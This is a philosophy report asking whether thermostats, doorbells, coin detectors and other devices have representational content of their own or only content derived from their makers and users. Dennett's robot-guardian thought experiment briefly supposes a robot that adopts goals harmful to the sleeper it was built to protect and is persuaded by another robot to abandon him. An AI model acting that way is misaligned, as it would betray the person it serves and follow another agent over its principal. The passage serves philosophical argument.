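# Do thermostats, cameras and other designed devices have representational content of their own?

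## What does it mean to ask whether a thermostat represents temperature?

A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature. In the philosophy of mind, it is a standard test case for theories of representation, which try to explain how one thing can be about another. A belief that the kitchen is cold is about the kitchen, and it is true or false depending on how warm the kitchen is. A map is about a town, and it can show a street in the wrong place. Inside an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of metal bends as the air warms, and people readily describe the strip in the same way, saying that it registers the temperature or gets it wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true. Among those who think they are, some hold that the strip is about the room only because people built it and use it for that purpose, while others think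 a designed device could represent something in its own right.

The thermostat is a useful example in this dispute because we fully understand how it works. Two people can agree on every movement of the metal and still disagree about whether the thermostat represents anything, so they must disagree about what representation is.

### How a bimetallic thermostat works

Manufacturers make the strip by bonding two metals, such as brass and steel, face to face. A metal bar lengthens when it warms, by an amount ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is its starting length, ΔT is the rise in temperature and α is a number that differs from metal to metal. *Bimetallic strip*, a UC Santa Barbara physics demonstration page, lists α as 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and 10.8 to 12.5 millionths for steel. When a ten-centimetre strip warms by one degree, the brass lengthens by just under two thousandths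 of a millimetre and the steel by a little over one. The bond stops the layers from sliding past each other, so the strip curls, with the brass on the outside of the curve. The strip is useful because its free end moves much further than the difference in length between the two metals.

One end of the strip is attached to the dial, and the other end is near an electrical contact. When the strip touches the contact, current flows and the heater runs until the strip pulls away. Turning the dial moves the attached end, which changes how cold the strip must get before it touches the contact.

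A thermostat set to 20 °C that switched at exactly that temperature would turn on and off rapidly, so designers build in a gap, often with a small magnet that holds the contact closed until the strip pulls hard enough. GlobalSpec's *Thermostats Information* describes a gap of half a degree on either side of the set point, so the contacts close at 19.5 °C, starting the heater, and open at 20.5 °C, stopping it. Between those temperatures the contacts stay as they were, so at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last cooling or warming. If everything works, a closed contact shows only that the strip is below 20.5 °C, and an open one only that it is above 19.5 °C. The bend of the strip indicates its temperature more precisely than the switch does.

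A lamp beside a thermostat can keep its strip at 21 °C while the room falls to 16 °C. The contacts then stay open, the heater stays off and the people in the room get cold. Advice about this common household problem describes it in two ways. The Government of Yukon warns that sunlight and warm appliances can make a thermostat read the room temperature "incorrectly", and the US Department of Energy speaks of "ghost readings". CBS News' *Don't Place Lamps Or Televisions Near Thermostat*, a tip about air conditioning, describes the thermostat simply as sensing heat from the appliances. That wording implies no error, because the heat is there and the thermostat responds to it.

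The strip is at 21 °C and has the bend that brass and steel have at 21 °C, so nothing is wrong with it as a piece of metal. To call it mistaken, one has to hold that its bend concerns the air in the room and not just the metal's own temperature, and then explain what makes that so. According to UC Santa Barbara, some thermostats include an "anticipator", a short wire that gently heats the strip while the furnace runs, so that the furnace stops a little early and the room does not get too warm. Like the lamp, the wire makes the strip warmer than the air. Yet no engineer would call the wire's heat a source of error, since the engineer put it there to control the room better. Whether extra heat is a fault or a feature seems to depend on what the strip is for, which the metal alone does not determine.

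### Indication, content and error

The content of a state is how it presents the world as being, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. A state that has content is a representation, and it misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, uses a car's fuel gauge to separate two parts of content. The gauge's topic is the petrol in the tank, and its comment on that topic might be that the tank is almost empty. The comment can be wrong while the topic stays the same. In the lamp case, the people who call the strip mistaken take its topic to be the room and its comment to be "at least 20.5 °C", or something close to it.

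Indication is a weaker relation, in which one state reliably depends on another, as smoke depends on fire. In *Building Belief*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, Stich (1990) says that if C indicates F, then C would not have occurred if F had not occurred. So whenever C indicates F, F is present, and false indication is impossible by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a probabilistic version, also from Dretske, in which the probability of F when C occurs is one, given the right background conditions.

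In the lamp example, the strip's bend depends on the room's temperature on an ordinary evening. With the lamp on, however, the strip could have the same bend whether the room was at 16 °C or 14 °C, so the bend no longer indicates the room's temperature. It still indicates the temperature of the strip, and it does not indicate anything false.

Some philosophers define indication more loosely. In Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, A indicates B if B is more probable given A than it is otherwise. On this definition, a strongly bent strip may indicate a warm room in general even if the strip occasionally bends that much in a cold one. The exception is unlikely, but nothing in the definition makes it an error. Similarly, a red sky in the morning may make rain more probable, but a dry day would not make the red sky incorrect.

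Saying that a state represents whatever causes it doesn't help either, because the state could then never be wrong. Martínez, who says nobody has ever held this view, illustrates the problem with a photograph. A red wall in normal light and a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb can produce the same picture. If the picture represents whatever causes it, its content must be that the wall is either red or white under a red bulb, which is true in both cases. Similarly, the thermostat's strip would represent that the room is warm or a lamp is nearby, so it would be correct even when the lamp had warmed it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

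Indication and causation both lack a standard that the strip could fail to meet. Many theories base such a standard on function, meaning what a thing is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but it is there to pump, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Theories on which content depends on functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. If the strip's function is to indicate how warm the room is, then it fails to do so on the evening of the lamp, and that failure gives "mistaken" a meaning. This works only if the function concerns the room and not just the metal, which someone who favours "merely warm" need not accept.

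### Where functions and contents come from

A thing's function is assigned if a designer or user gave it the job, and acquired if selection or learning kept the thing because it did the job. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) surveys the literature on artifacts, where some authors trace assigned functions to the designer's intentions and others to the practices and goals of users. To illustrate acquired functions, Stich describes one of Dretske's central cases, a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on because pressing then brings food. Some state in the rat's brain already indicated the light before training. Training connects that state to bar-pressing, and on Dretske's view this gives the state the function of indicating the light. No one had to intend that this particular state have that function. Dretske holds that the function of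 the thermostat's strip, however, is settled by the designer.

Contents also differ in origin. A state has derived content only because someone intends, uses or interprets it in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction, which mean what they do because people have collectively arranged it. Derived content is still real content, since the octagon does mean stop. Original content, or content of a thing's own, does not come from anyone else's thoughts, purposes or conventions. Many philosophers believe that human thoughts have it, since someone can think about a percentage without any arrangement about the sign.

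To attribute as-if content to a device is to speak as if it had content when it has none. Explain that Stuff's *Thermostats* describes an electric kettle that "knows" when to switch itself off, using quotation marks to show that the word isn't meant literally. *Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, including a falling stone and a thermostat. One could describe the stone as wanting to reach the ground, but that would not explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more easily. The thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described as a mere mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as something with a goal ("make sure the temperature stays close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The convenience of an as-if description doesn't show whether it is literally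 true.

### Three other devices, and the question of who uses the signal

Three other devices are useful comparisons. In a film camera, light from the lens leaves a pattern on the film, which stays there until someone develops the film and looks at it. No part of the camera works differently because of what the picture shows. An autofocus camera has a sensor that responds to how sharp the image is and a motor that moves the lens until the image is sharp. In a car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank moves a needle on the dashboard, and the driver reads the needle and decides whether to stop for petrol. If the driver didn't stop, the car would run until the tank was empty, whatever the needle showed.

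The vocabulary for these differences comes largely from Ruth Millikan, who built a theory of content around it. The producer is the mechanism that makes a signal, and the consumer is the mechanism whose own work the signal guides. In the thermostat, the strip is the producer, its bend is the signal, and the circuit that switches the heater is the obvious candidate for a consumer. In the self-focusing camera, the sensor is the producer and the motor is a candidate consumer, both inside one case. The fuel gauge's consumer is the driver. The film camera has no consumer until a person looks at the photograph. Martínez points out that tree rings are similar, since people can learn a tree's age from them but nothing in the tree reads them.

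Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, draws a related distinction. Asking whether a squiggle on paper is a representation normally means asking whether it represents something for someone. Asking whether a set of switches or a pattern of nerve cells represents means asking whether it has the function of representing within a larger system. Müller argues that a thermostat's bimetal strip has the function of measuring temperature because people put it there to do that, and that it would apparently lose this function if they used it for something else. He concludes that the strip is a representation for us. He classes it with the Weather Rock, a stone that hangs from a tree at an Australian club, next to a sign explaining that when the rock is wet it is raining and when it swings it is windy.

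The comparison between the rock and the strip holds only in part. People gave both of them their roles, and could end those roles by changing what they use them for. But only a person responds to the rock as a sign of the weather, whereas the thermostat's circuit responds to the strip even in an empty house. The strip has a function within a larger system because people gave it one, so it seems to fit both sides of Müller's distinction. Müller doubts whether even evolution gives anything a function in its own right, but leaves the matter open. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, go further in the strip's favour. They treat the system under control as the user of its controller, and they do not require a user to be human or conscious. However, they call that system a stand-in for an ultimate user, so their account still includes people.

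### Three questions in one

The question "Does a thermostat represent temperature?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether the thermostat represents anything at all, or whether we only talk as if it does. The second is whether any content it has is its own or derived from people. The third is whether the state with that content is a mental state, something like a perception or a belief.

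The first two questions can have different answers. It is natural to say that the fuel gauge represents the level of petrol, since it can be stuck at "full" while the tank is empty. It is equally natural to say that it does so only because carmakers and drivers gave it that job, which makes the answer to the first question yes and the answer to the second no. An argument about one question may therefore not affect the other. If the strip got its function from an engineer, that is a reason to suspect that its content is derived, but no reason to think that it has no content. If nothing inside a film camera uses the image, that bears on whether the image represents anything for the camera, regardless of who designed the camera and for what purpose.

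Even if a thermostat represents temperature and that content is its own, whether it has a mind remains an open question. Dretske requires very little for representation. On his account, a doorbell represents the position of its button because it has the function of indicating whether someone is pressing it. He does not conclude that doorbells perceive or believe anything. He starts from systems that take in information and use it to control behaviour in order to understand perception and belief, but he allows that a mind may need more.

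## Why say that a device's content belongs to its makers and users?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), a founder of artificial intelligence research, credited the thermostat with more than almost anyone else has. He argued that it is legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs. He ascribed three to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on.

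McCarthy counts such a description as legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and as useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks one set of ascribed beliefs is better than another if the beliefs are consistent, if they change sensibly as new information comes in, and if the machine does what they imply would serve its goals. Other things being equal, fewer beliefs are better, so we should ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat meets these standards, although McCarthy admits that we can understand it well without mentioning beliefs, and that he makes the claim partly as a provocation. The description adds generality, because thermostats with quite different mechanisms can share the same three beliefs. It can also help with repairs. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say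 that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since the repairer can then look elsewhere for the fault.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is metaphor. In this report's terms, those beliefs have only as-if content. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle thinks this comes naturally because our tools extend our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality (aboutness) to them. Real beliefs, he says, can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he sees no prospect of showing that a piece of metal on the wall has such states. He adds that if thermostats had beliefs, a theory of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

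McCarthy thought Searle had misunderstood him. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denies that all machinery has beliefs and excludes telephones and light switches. He argues that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. A child who hears that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" learns something true about how to turn off the furnace. McCarthy compares the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need them if there were nothing larger to count.

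This dispute settles less about the strip than it might seem to. McCarthy's test concerns what a description does for the person who gives it, so a thermostat could pass even if all its content came from us. He says himself that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. Searle acknowledges that he gives no argument for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs. His remarks about anxious and dogmatic beliefs also don't apply to simpler kinds of content, since a fuel gauge's reading can be wrong without being anxious or dogmatic.

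Searle argues for a related claim about computers, that whatever intentionality they seem to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to match shapes and produces answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The example may not apply to a bimetallic thermostat, because it runs no program and its strip is in contact with the air. But Searle also considers a robot whose camera supplies some of the symbols. The man in the room still doesn't know that they come from a camera, or what is in front of it, so Searle thinks the causal link adds nothing.

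He later went further. *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, summarises his view that even the symbols in a computer exist only because observers read them into the physics. That is more plausible for computers than for thermostats. A certain voltage counts as a 1 only by convention, whereas brass lengthens more than steel whatever people decide. If the strip's content comes from people, it must be for some reason other than how the strip responds to heat.

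### The doorbell

Dretske gave such a reason in *Misrepresentation* (1986). When a doorbell is working, its ringing indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit rings the bell while nobody is at the door, the ringing indicates at most that current is flowing through the bell. Current is flowing, so nothing about the ringing is false. People in the house will still call it a false alarm. Feser (2010), who retells the example, explains that they can do so because a doorbell's function is to signal to them that someone is pressing the button, and that this function comes from them.

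Dretske uses the term "functional meaning" for the meaning that a doorbell's ringing keeps even when a short circuit causes it. The ringing has the functional meaning that someone is pressing the button if the bell has the function of indicating the button's condition and performs that function partly by ringing when someone presses the button. Neither condition requires that anyone is pressing it now, so the ringing can be false.

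A signal can be false only relative to what it is supposed to indicate, and what a doorbell is supposed to indicate depends on what people want it for. So whether the bell's signal can be false depends on people. If a state that could never be false has no content, then the bell's content depends on people too, and is in that sense derived.

We can test the argument by changing the bell's purpose without changing its wiring. Suppose the short circuit happens only when a pipe leaks inside the wall, and the family, no longer expecting visitors, decides to keep the bell as a leak alarm. Their decision reverses which rings are mistakes. A ring caused by a leak is now correct, and a ring caused by a visitor is a false alarm.

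What a device indicates can change while its job stays the same. Stich reports Dretske's remark that in a neighbourhood where animals often press the buttons, a ringing doorbell does not indicate a person at the door. If a family moved to such a neighbourhood, their doorbell would indicate less, but its job would be the same as before, and they would complain that it did the job badly.

An assigned function also makes a device's content definite. Content is harder to determine when no one has assigned a function. Stich points out that the brain state in Dretske's example of a bar-pressing rat indicates many things besides the light, such as that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will now produce food. He says he has no idea how to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. The bend of a thermostat's strip also indicates more than one thing,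 but the designer's purpose determines which one is its content.

### Which part of a gauge's meaning is assigned?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske bases a general theory of representation on functions of this kind. He defines a representational system, in a passage Stich quotes, as "any system whose function it is to indicate how things stand" with something else. He sorts these systems by where they get their power to indicate and where they get the function of indicating.

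In a purely conventional system, people make the signs depend on what they represent and also give them their function. Someone explaining a basketball play, for example, might use coins and pieces of popcorn to stand for the players. A coin's position is connected to a player only through the person who moves it. Instruments such as fuel gauges, thermometers and a thermostat's strip are different, because their states depend on what they measure whether or not anyone is interested. People only choose one of the things an instrument indicates and give the instrument the function of indicating it. In natural systems of representation, such as an animal's senses, people supply neither the dependence nor the function.

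Sorting meaning into natural and conventional makes it easy to overlook instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* says it is unclear whether anything could have a meaning that was both natural and assigned. The strip isn't quite an example, because only its dependence on temperature is natural and only its job is assigned. So saying that the strip's content belongs to its makers means that they chose which failures of the connection between metal and heat would count as errors, not that they invented the connection.

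Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) simplifies the scheme to two kinds of representation, conventional and natural, which differ in whether the function comes from us. One of his examples is a speedometer that works by measuring how fast the axle turns. Suppose the manufacturer sells it with a blank dial. A driver with ordinary tyres writes "50" where the pointer sits when the car is doing 50 miles an hour. Another driver writes "60" at the same position because her tyres are larger and her car travels further with each turn of the axle. When the pointers are both at that position, the axles are turning at the same rate, but one speedometer represents 50 miles an hour and the other represents 60.

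On Dretske's view, thoughts and experiences are natural representations. According to *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark has the content "it's dark". In animals, biology determines what a state is supposed to indicate. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes Dretske as trying to show how a physical thing could have meaning that is not derived. So Dretske denies the thermostat original content because of where its functions come from, not because it is physical or simple.

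### Does assigned meaning make any difference to the machine?

In a 1985 lecture, *Machines and the Mental*, Dretske offered a reason why it matters whose purposes are involved. Beckermann quotes the lecture at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding meaning as a mark of the mental"). Dretske's main example is a police dog that barks or wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense means that marijuana is near. The state also causes the tail to move, but according to Dretske, the fact that it has this meaning does not explain the movement. When he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, the meaning does explain the movement. He thinks the same difference separates machines from the people who use them.

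In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) similarly concluded about computers that symbols are not information unless they have some relevance for the entity that manipulates them. A calculator's display of 12 may stand for eggs to one user and euros to another, though the calculator goes through the same electrical changes for both.

For meaning that people have assigned, the argument can be set out like this:

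1. What a part of a machine causes depends on its physical properties and its connections to other parts.
2. People can assign the part a different meaning, or none, without changing those properties or connections.
3. So the machine would behave in the same way whatever meaning people assigned to the part.
4. If so, the assigned meaning does not explain what the machine does.
5. A state's content is the machine's own only if the fact that it has that content helps to explain what the machine does.
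6. So a meaning that people have assigned is not content of the machine's own.

The fifth premise goes beyond the quoted passages. Dretske concluded in the lecture that dogs and machines detect marijuana without thinking about it, but he allowed that the dog's state has the same content as his own. Content that has no effect may still be content, and the dog's state is not connected with marijuana merely because someone says it is. The argument applies to original content only if we add that content must have some effect in a system before it belongs to that system.

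The argument also seems, at first, to prove something false about thermostats. If we replaced the strip of brass and steel with one made of two layers of brass, the new strip would lengthen in the heat but wouldn't curl, and the heater would no longer respond to the temperature of the room. So the bend's dependence on temperature affects what the thermostat does. Dretske would agree, since he says in the lecture that correlations can affect how a system treats a sign, just as a difference in weight affects a beam balance.

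The only causally idle fact is that the strip is *supposed* to indicate the room's temperature. In the lamp case, the contacts stay open because the strip is at 21 °C. They would also stay open if the room were at 21 °C, or if the owner had decided that the device was a lamp detector. The current is the same whether the strip is doing its job, failing at it or doing some other job.

Even this holds only while the device is running, because the job does help to explain why the device exists. Dretske used a distinction between triggering and structuring causes for this in 1988, and Rupert explains it in *Representation and Mental Representation*. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and meaning is not usually a cause of this kind. When an opera singer's high note breaks a glass, the meaning of the words plays no part. A structuring cause explains why one kind of event leads to another. Rupert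 imagines someone who has an internal state that occurs when cows are present, and occasionally when a horse looks like a cow. Fetching a milking stool has worked out well when cows were present, so learning has connected the state to fetching stools and not saddles. Dretske thinks the state's content explains the behaviour because cows are the reason this connection exists, although each trip to fetch the stool has a physical trigger.

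By that standard, what the strip indicates is not idle either. An engineer connected the strip to the contact because the strip's bend depends on temperature. That dependence explains why the heater has this switch rather than another, much as the cows explain the stool. But the explanation for the thermostat involves what an engineer knew and wanted, while the explanation for the animal involves only the animal's own history of success. So the repaired idleness argument rests on the same consideration as the doorbell example, which is whose purposes explain the signal's use, and it isn't an independent reason to think that the thermostat's content is derived.

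Beckermann objected in 1989 that the argument, unless repaired, applies to people as well. If a sign's meaning alone could make someone shout "Fire!", she would have to shout at every sign with that meaning, including a sentence in a language she had never learned. If the meaning has its effect only together with the sign's physical form, Beckermann says, it should be true that she would not have shouted had the sign meant something else. He tests this with the example of a dog, Hasso, who has learned that a bell means a full bowl in the kitchen. Hasso's owner then starts ringing the bell only when it rains. The bell's meaning has changed, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He runs because of what he has come to associate with the bell, and Beckermann thinks people also act on such associations.

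Other philosophers have had the same worry about human thoughts. *It Is What You Think* cites Jerry Fodor's term for this worry, "epiphobia", the fear that our mental states could have had exactly the same effects without their contents. If a system lacked content of its own just because it would run the same way under a different interpretation, we could not be confident that people had any.

Dretske's two arguments rule out original content in every artifact only if nothing but the purposes of designers and users could give an artifact's states the function of indicating something. This is true of doorbells and bimetallic thermostats, but neither argument shows that it must be true of everything people build. Dretske later held that learning could give an artifact original content.

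### Does all content begin in minds?

Another argument for the same verdict on the thermostat starts from the premise that borrowed content must have a source. People had to think about stopping before they could arrange for a red octagon to mean stop. If those thoughts also got their content from an arrangement, other thoughts would have been needed to make that arrangement. The series has to end with something that is about the world without anyone having arranged it, and the obvious candidates are states of mind.

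Some philosophers say more specifically that it ends in conscious experience. *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality* (Oreffo 2019) gives one reason. When you look straight at a circular disk, it seems impossible for your experience to keep feeling exactly the same but start representing the disk as square. People can, however, change what a sign represents. The drivers in Dretske's example could write whatever they liked beside the pointer, and people could use a drawing of a circle to stand for a square. If no one can reassign the content of an experience, it seems that no one assigned that content in the first place.

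Oreffo's own thesis is broader, and covers mental states that are not conscious. It depends on a definition: a representation is derivative if the fact that some other representation represents something is at least part of what makes it represent. Oreffo then argues for three claims:

1. Everything mental is intentional, in the sense of being about or directed on something.
2. Everything that is both mental and intentional is nonderivatively intentional.
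3. Everything that is nonderivatively intentional is mental.

Together these make original content the mark of the mental, something that all mental states and nothing else have. The third claim is the one that matters for the thermostat. The strip is not a mental state, so if it represents the temperature, its content must be derivative. The definition makes that easy to accept, since an engineer's thought about room temperature need only be part of what makes the strip represent the room.

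Oreffo supports the third claim by arguing first that words and other conventional signs get their content from minds, and then that pictures do too. This is plausible, because people produce words and pictures for people to understand. It is less clear what to say about signals that nobody interprets. Certain cells in the pancreas release insulin in response to the level of sugar in the blood. On a theory like Dretske's, these cells could have the function of indicating the sugar level, and could indicate it wrongly, even though nobody intended them to have that function. They would then have original content without a mind. To keep the third claim, one has to say that the cells represent nothing or that they represent the sugar level only figuratively, and a survey of words and pictures gives no reason to say either.

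Restricting original content to conscious states raises a further problem. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and under this restriction that belief must get its content from conscious thoughts at other times. Oreffo rejects the restriction. The experience of the disk shows at most that some conscious states have content that nobody assigned. That is compatible with other things having such content, so the experience doesn't establish the restriction either.

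Even if original content occurred only in minds, or only in conscious ones, one would also need to show that no artifact could have a mind, or be conscious, to conclude that no artifact could have original content. Oreffo's claims don't imply this, and the first two imply that if an artifact did have mental states, those states would have original content. Searle, though dismissive of the thermostat, says that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the causes of thought in the brain. He says it might even do so with a different chemistry from ours, and regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

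## Is human content derived in the same way?

If derived content must ultimately come from something with original content, human thought seems the natural source. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau likewise traces the meaning of sentences back to thoughts and concludes that we need an account of original meaning. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett accepts that derived content must have an original source but denies that human thought is that source. He argues that evolution designed people much as engineers design machines, so if a machine's content is derived, ours is too.

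Dennett traces the essay to a discussion with Jerry Fodor and others about how representations can be wrong. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug, a worthless disc that passes for a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artifacts and such a machine has only derived content. Dennett thought this reply revealed what they really disagreed about, and he built his argument around the example.

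### The coin detector that moves to Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device for testing coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A disc with the right weight, thickness, diameter and material also produces Q, and we would call that a mistake. We could instead say that Q means "quarter or suitable disc" and is always correct. Dennett argues that Q means "quarter" only because the people who design, build, own and use the device intend it to detect quarters.

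Now suppose the device is moved to Panama. Dennett reports that American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. People can easily tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine can't. Once the device is working in a Panamanian drinks machine, it is right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept a US quarter, although it works just as it did before.

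The first coin after the move is a harder case. Dennett imagines that the device's counter reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and that nobody resets it before the move. A customer in Panama then inserts a quarter-balboa. Has the device correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or has it mistaken one for a US quarter? Examining the mechanism wouldn't settle the question, because a detector made to order for the Panamanian government could have the same parts.

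Dennett agrees with Millikan that what the device's response means depends on what the device was selected for. Suppose the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas. Then detecting them is its job, and it gets the first coin right. If the device reached Panama by accident, its response to the first coin means nothing, though its later responses will mean something once people notice that it is useful and put it to work. The reason someone picked the device for this job distinguishes the two kinds of coin. Its abilities don't, since it could always respond to both, and going by its maker's original purpose would make every quarter-balboa a mistake forever. Millikan's notion of proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do given the history that explains its existence, applies the same idea to living things.

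Dretske and Searle could accept all of this, because it concerns only an artifact. Their disagreement with Dennett begins when he applies the same rules to a person. He imagines a planet just like Earth except that it has "schmorses" instead of horses, and only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the difference. Someone takes Jones there from Earth and shows him a schmorse. Many philosophers would say there must be a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact about Jones, any more than about the coin detector.

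### The robot that guards a sleeper

A coin detector might seem to have no content of its own because it is so simple. Dennett's next example is a much more capable machine. In his thought experiment, you want to live in the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule and can move away from danger.

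You will be asleep, so the robot will have to find its own energy and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or form alliances with their robots. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve and some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you. It will also be able to monitor its internal states and tell people what it takes those states to mean.

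Anyone who holds that no artifact can have original content must deny that this robot has it, however well it plans and talks. Dennett then points out that the story resembles Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, in which organisms are survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot respond quickly to what happens around them, but organisms with senses and brains can, and this helps the genes survive. An organism can also pursue interests that conflict with those of its genes, just as the robot can pursue interests that conflict with the sleeper's.

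The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot has no content of its own, because its makers designed it to serve a purpose that was theirs.
2. Natural selection designed human beings as machines for preserving their genes.
3. The robot could have the abilities that seem to set us apart, such as learning, planning and reporting on its own states.
4. So human beings have no content of their own either.

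In a passage quoted in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006), Dennett allows us to call our own intentionality real, but says that it is "highly derived, and in just the same way" as that of our robots, maps and books. He adds that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. He also concludes that the content of our thoughts is as open to indeterminacy as the coin detector's, so when the evidence supports more than one account of what a state is for, there may be no further fact about what it means.

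Dennett borrows the first premise from his opponents, and someone could run the argument in the opposite direction. If human thoughts have content of their own, and evolution designed us to preserve our genes, then a thing can serve a purpose that came from elsewhere and still have content of its own, so the robot might have it too. The example is therefore a problem for people who credit humans with original content and deny it to every possible artifact, but it doesn't show which of these two views they should give up. To show that human content is derived, Dennett needs natural selection to stand in the same relation to us as the engineers do to the robot.

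### Does "derived" mean the same thing in both cases?

Dennett first says that our content derives from the intentionality of our genes. But he immediately notes that genes have only as-if content, because they are molecules and can't represent or plan anything. He therefore turns to natural selection as a whole, which he often calls Mother Nature. He says that selection also represents nothing but can still be sensitive to reasons. For example, hearts are common because they circulate blood, although nobody ever had that reason in mind.

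The state of the vending machine's coin detector is about quarter-balboas partly because the franchise holder has a thought about quarter-balboas. The frog's case differs in an important way, because when its ancestors evolved to catch flies, there was no earlier thought about flies from which its brain could inherit content. Derived content in the usual sense comes from a thinker, and natural selection is not a thinker, so evolution does not make the frog's content derived.

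Dennett uses "derived" more broadly, for any content that comes from a further source. Our content may well be derived in that sense, but few of his opponents need to deny this. Fred Adams, a philosopher who defends nonderived content, says in the University of Delaware's *Prof's book examines where thought begins and ends* that calling content nonderived does not mean it has no explanation, and that there will be a causal story about how it arises.

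Nanay makes a similar point about his shirt, which is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning. Nobody would say its colour is derived from his carefulness. So even if natural selection helps to explain human content, something more is needed to make that content derived. For computers, Nanay thinks the extra element is that the programmer's work is enough by itself to explain the computer's function. What the computer actually does also depends on other things, such as a working power supply.

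He then argues that selection does not explain the functions of our organs and minds in the same way. A designer can give a function to a particular corkscrew, or to a type of corkscrew that a factory produces in large numbers. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, and it can explain the function of yours only if yours is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to say what makes them the same type:

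- **A shared function.** This is circular, because the function of your heart is what we wanted to explain.
- **A shared form.** Fish and crocodiles have very different hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Shared descent.** An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg.

One could amend the third answer by counting only recent ancestors, but one would then have to define "recent". Nanay thinks we would have to say "since selection began to favour a different job", which appeals to function again.

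That last step is open to question. At some point in the eagle's ancestry, selection began to favour limbs for flying over limbs for walking, and we could establish when this happened without first saying what this eagle's wing is for. If Nanay is right, however, selection doesn't explain why hearts have the function of pumping blood. That would be a problem for many teleosemantic theories as well as for Dennett, because they depend on explanations of that kind. The shirt example challenges Dennett without casting doubt on those explanations.

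Nanay also describes a dispute about whether selection can explain an individual's traits. According to Elliott Sober, selection only eliminates organisms. If an animal has a useful trait because it inherited a mutation that arose in its mother, the death of the mother's sibling, which lacked the mutation, does not explain why the animal has the trait. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. If Sober is right, natural selection may not be even a partial source of human content, in which case Dennett's comparison fails whatever "derived" means.

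Adams and Aizawa (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, reply to a companion essay in which Dennett uses the same comparison with genes. They find four claims that he appears to want to establish:

1. People have no original content.
2. Whatever content people do have is derived.
3. Original and derived content are not really two different kinds.
4. Nothing at all has original content.

They argue that he fails to establish any of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also don't fit together easily. If there is no distinction between original and derived content, it makes no sense to say that humans have only the derived kind. If nothing has original content, it is unclear what human content derives from. Dennett says that if anything deserves to be called original, it is the intentionality of natural selection. But if selection literally has intentionality, then original intentionality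 exists after all. If selection has only as-if intentionality, then our thoughts somehow got real content from a source that has none.

Adams and Aizawa accept that human development may produce some innate representations, but they say that genes do not use them. Their case also does not depend on thoughts coming before language. They argue that if thoughts got their content from language, language would have the nonderived content that Dennett says cannot exist.

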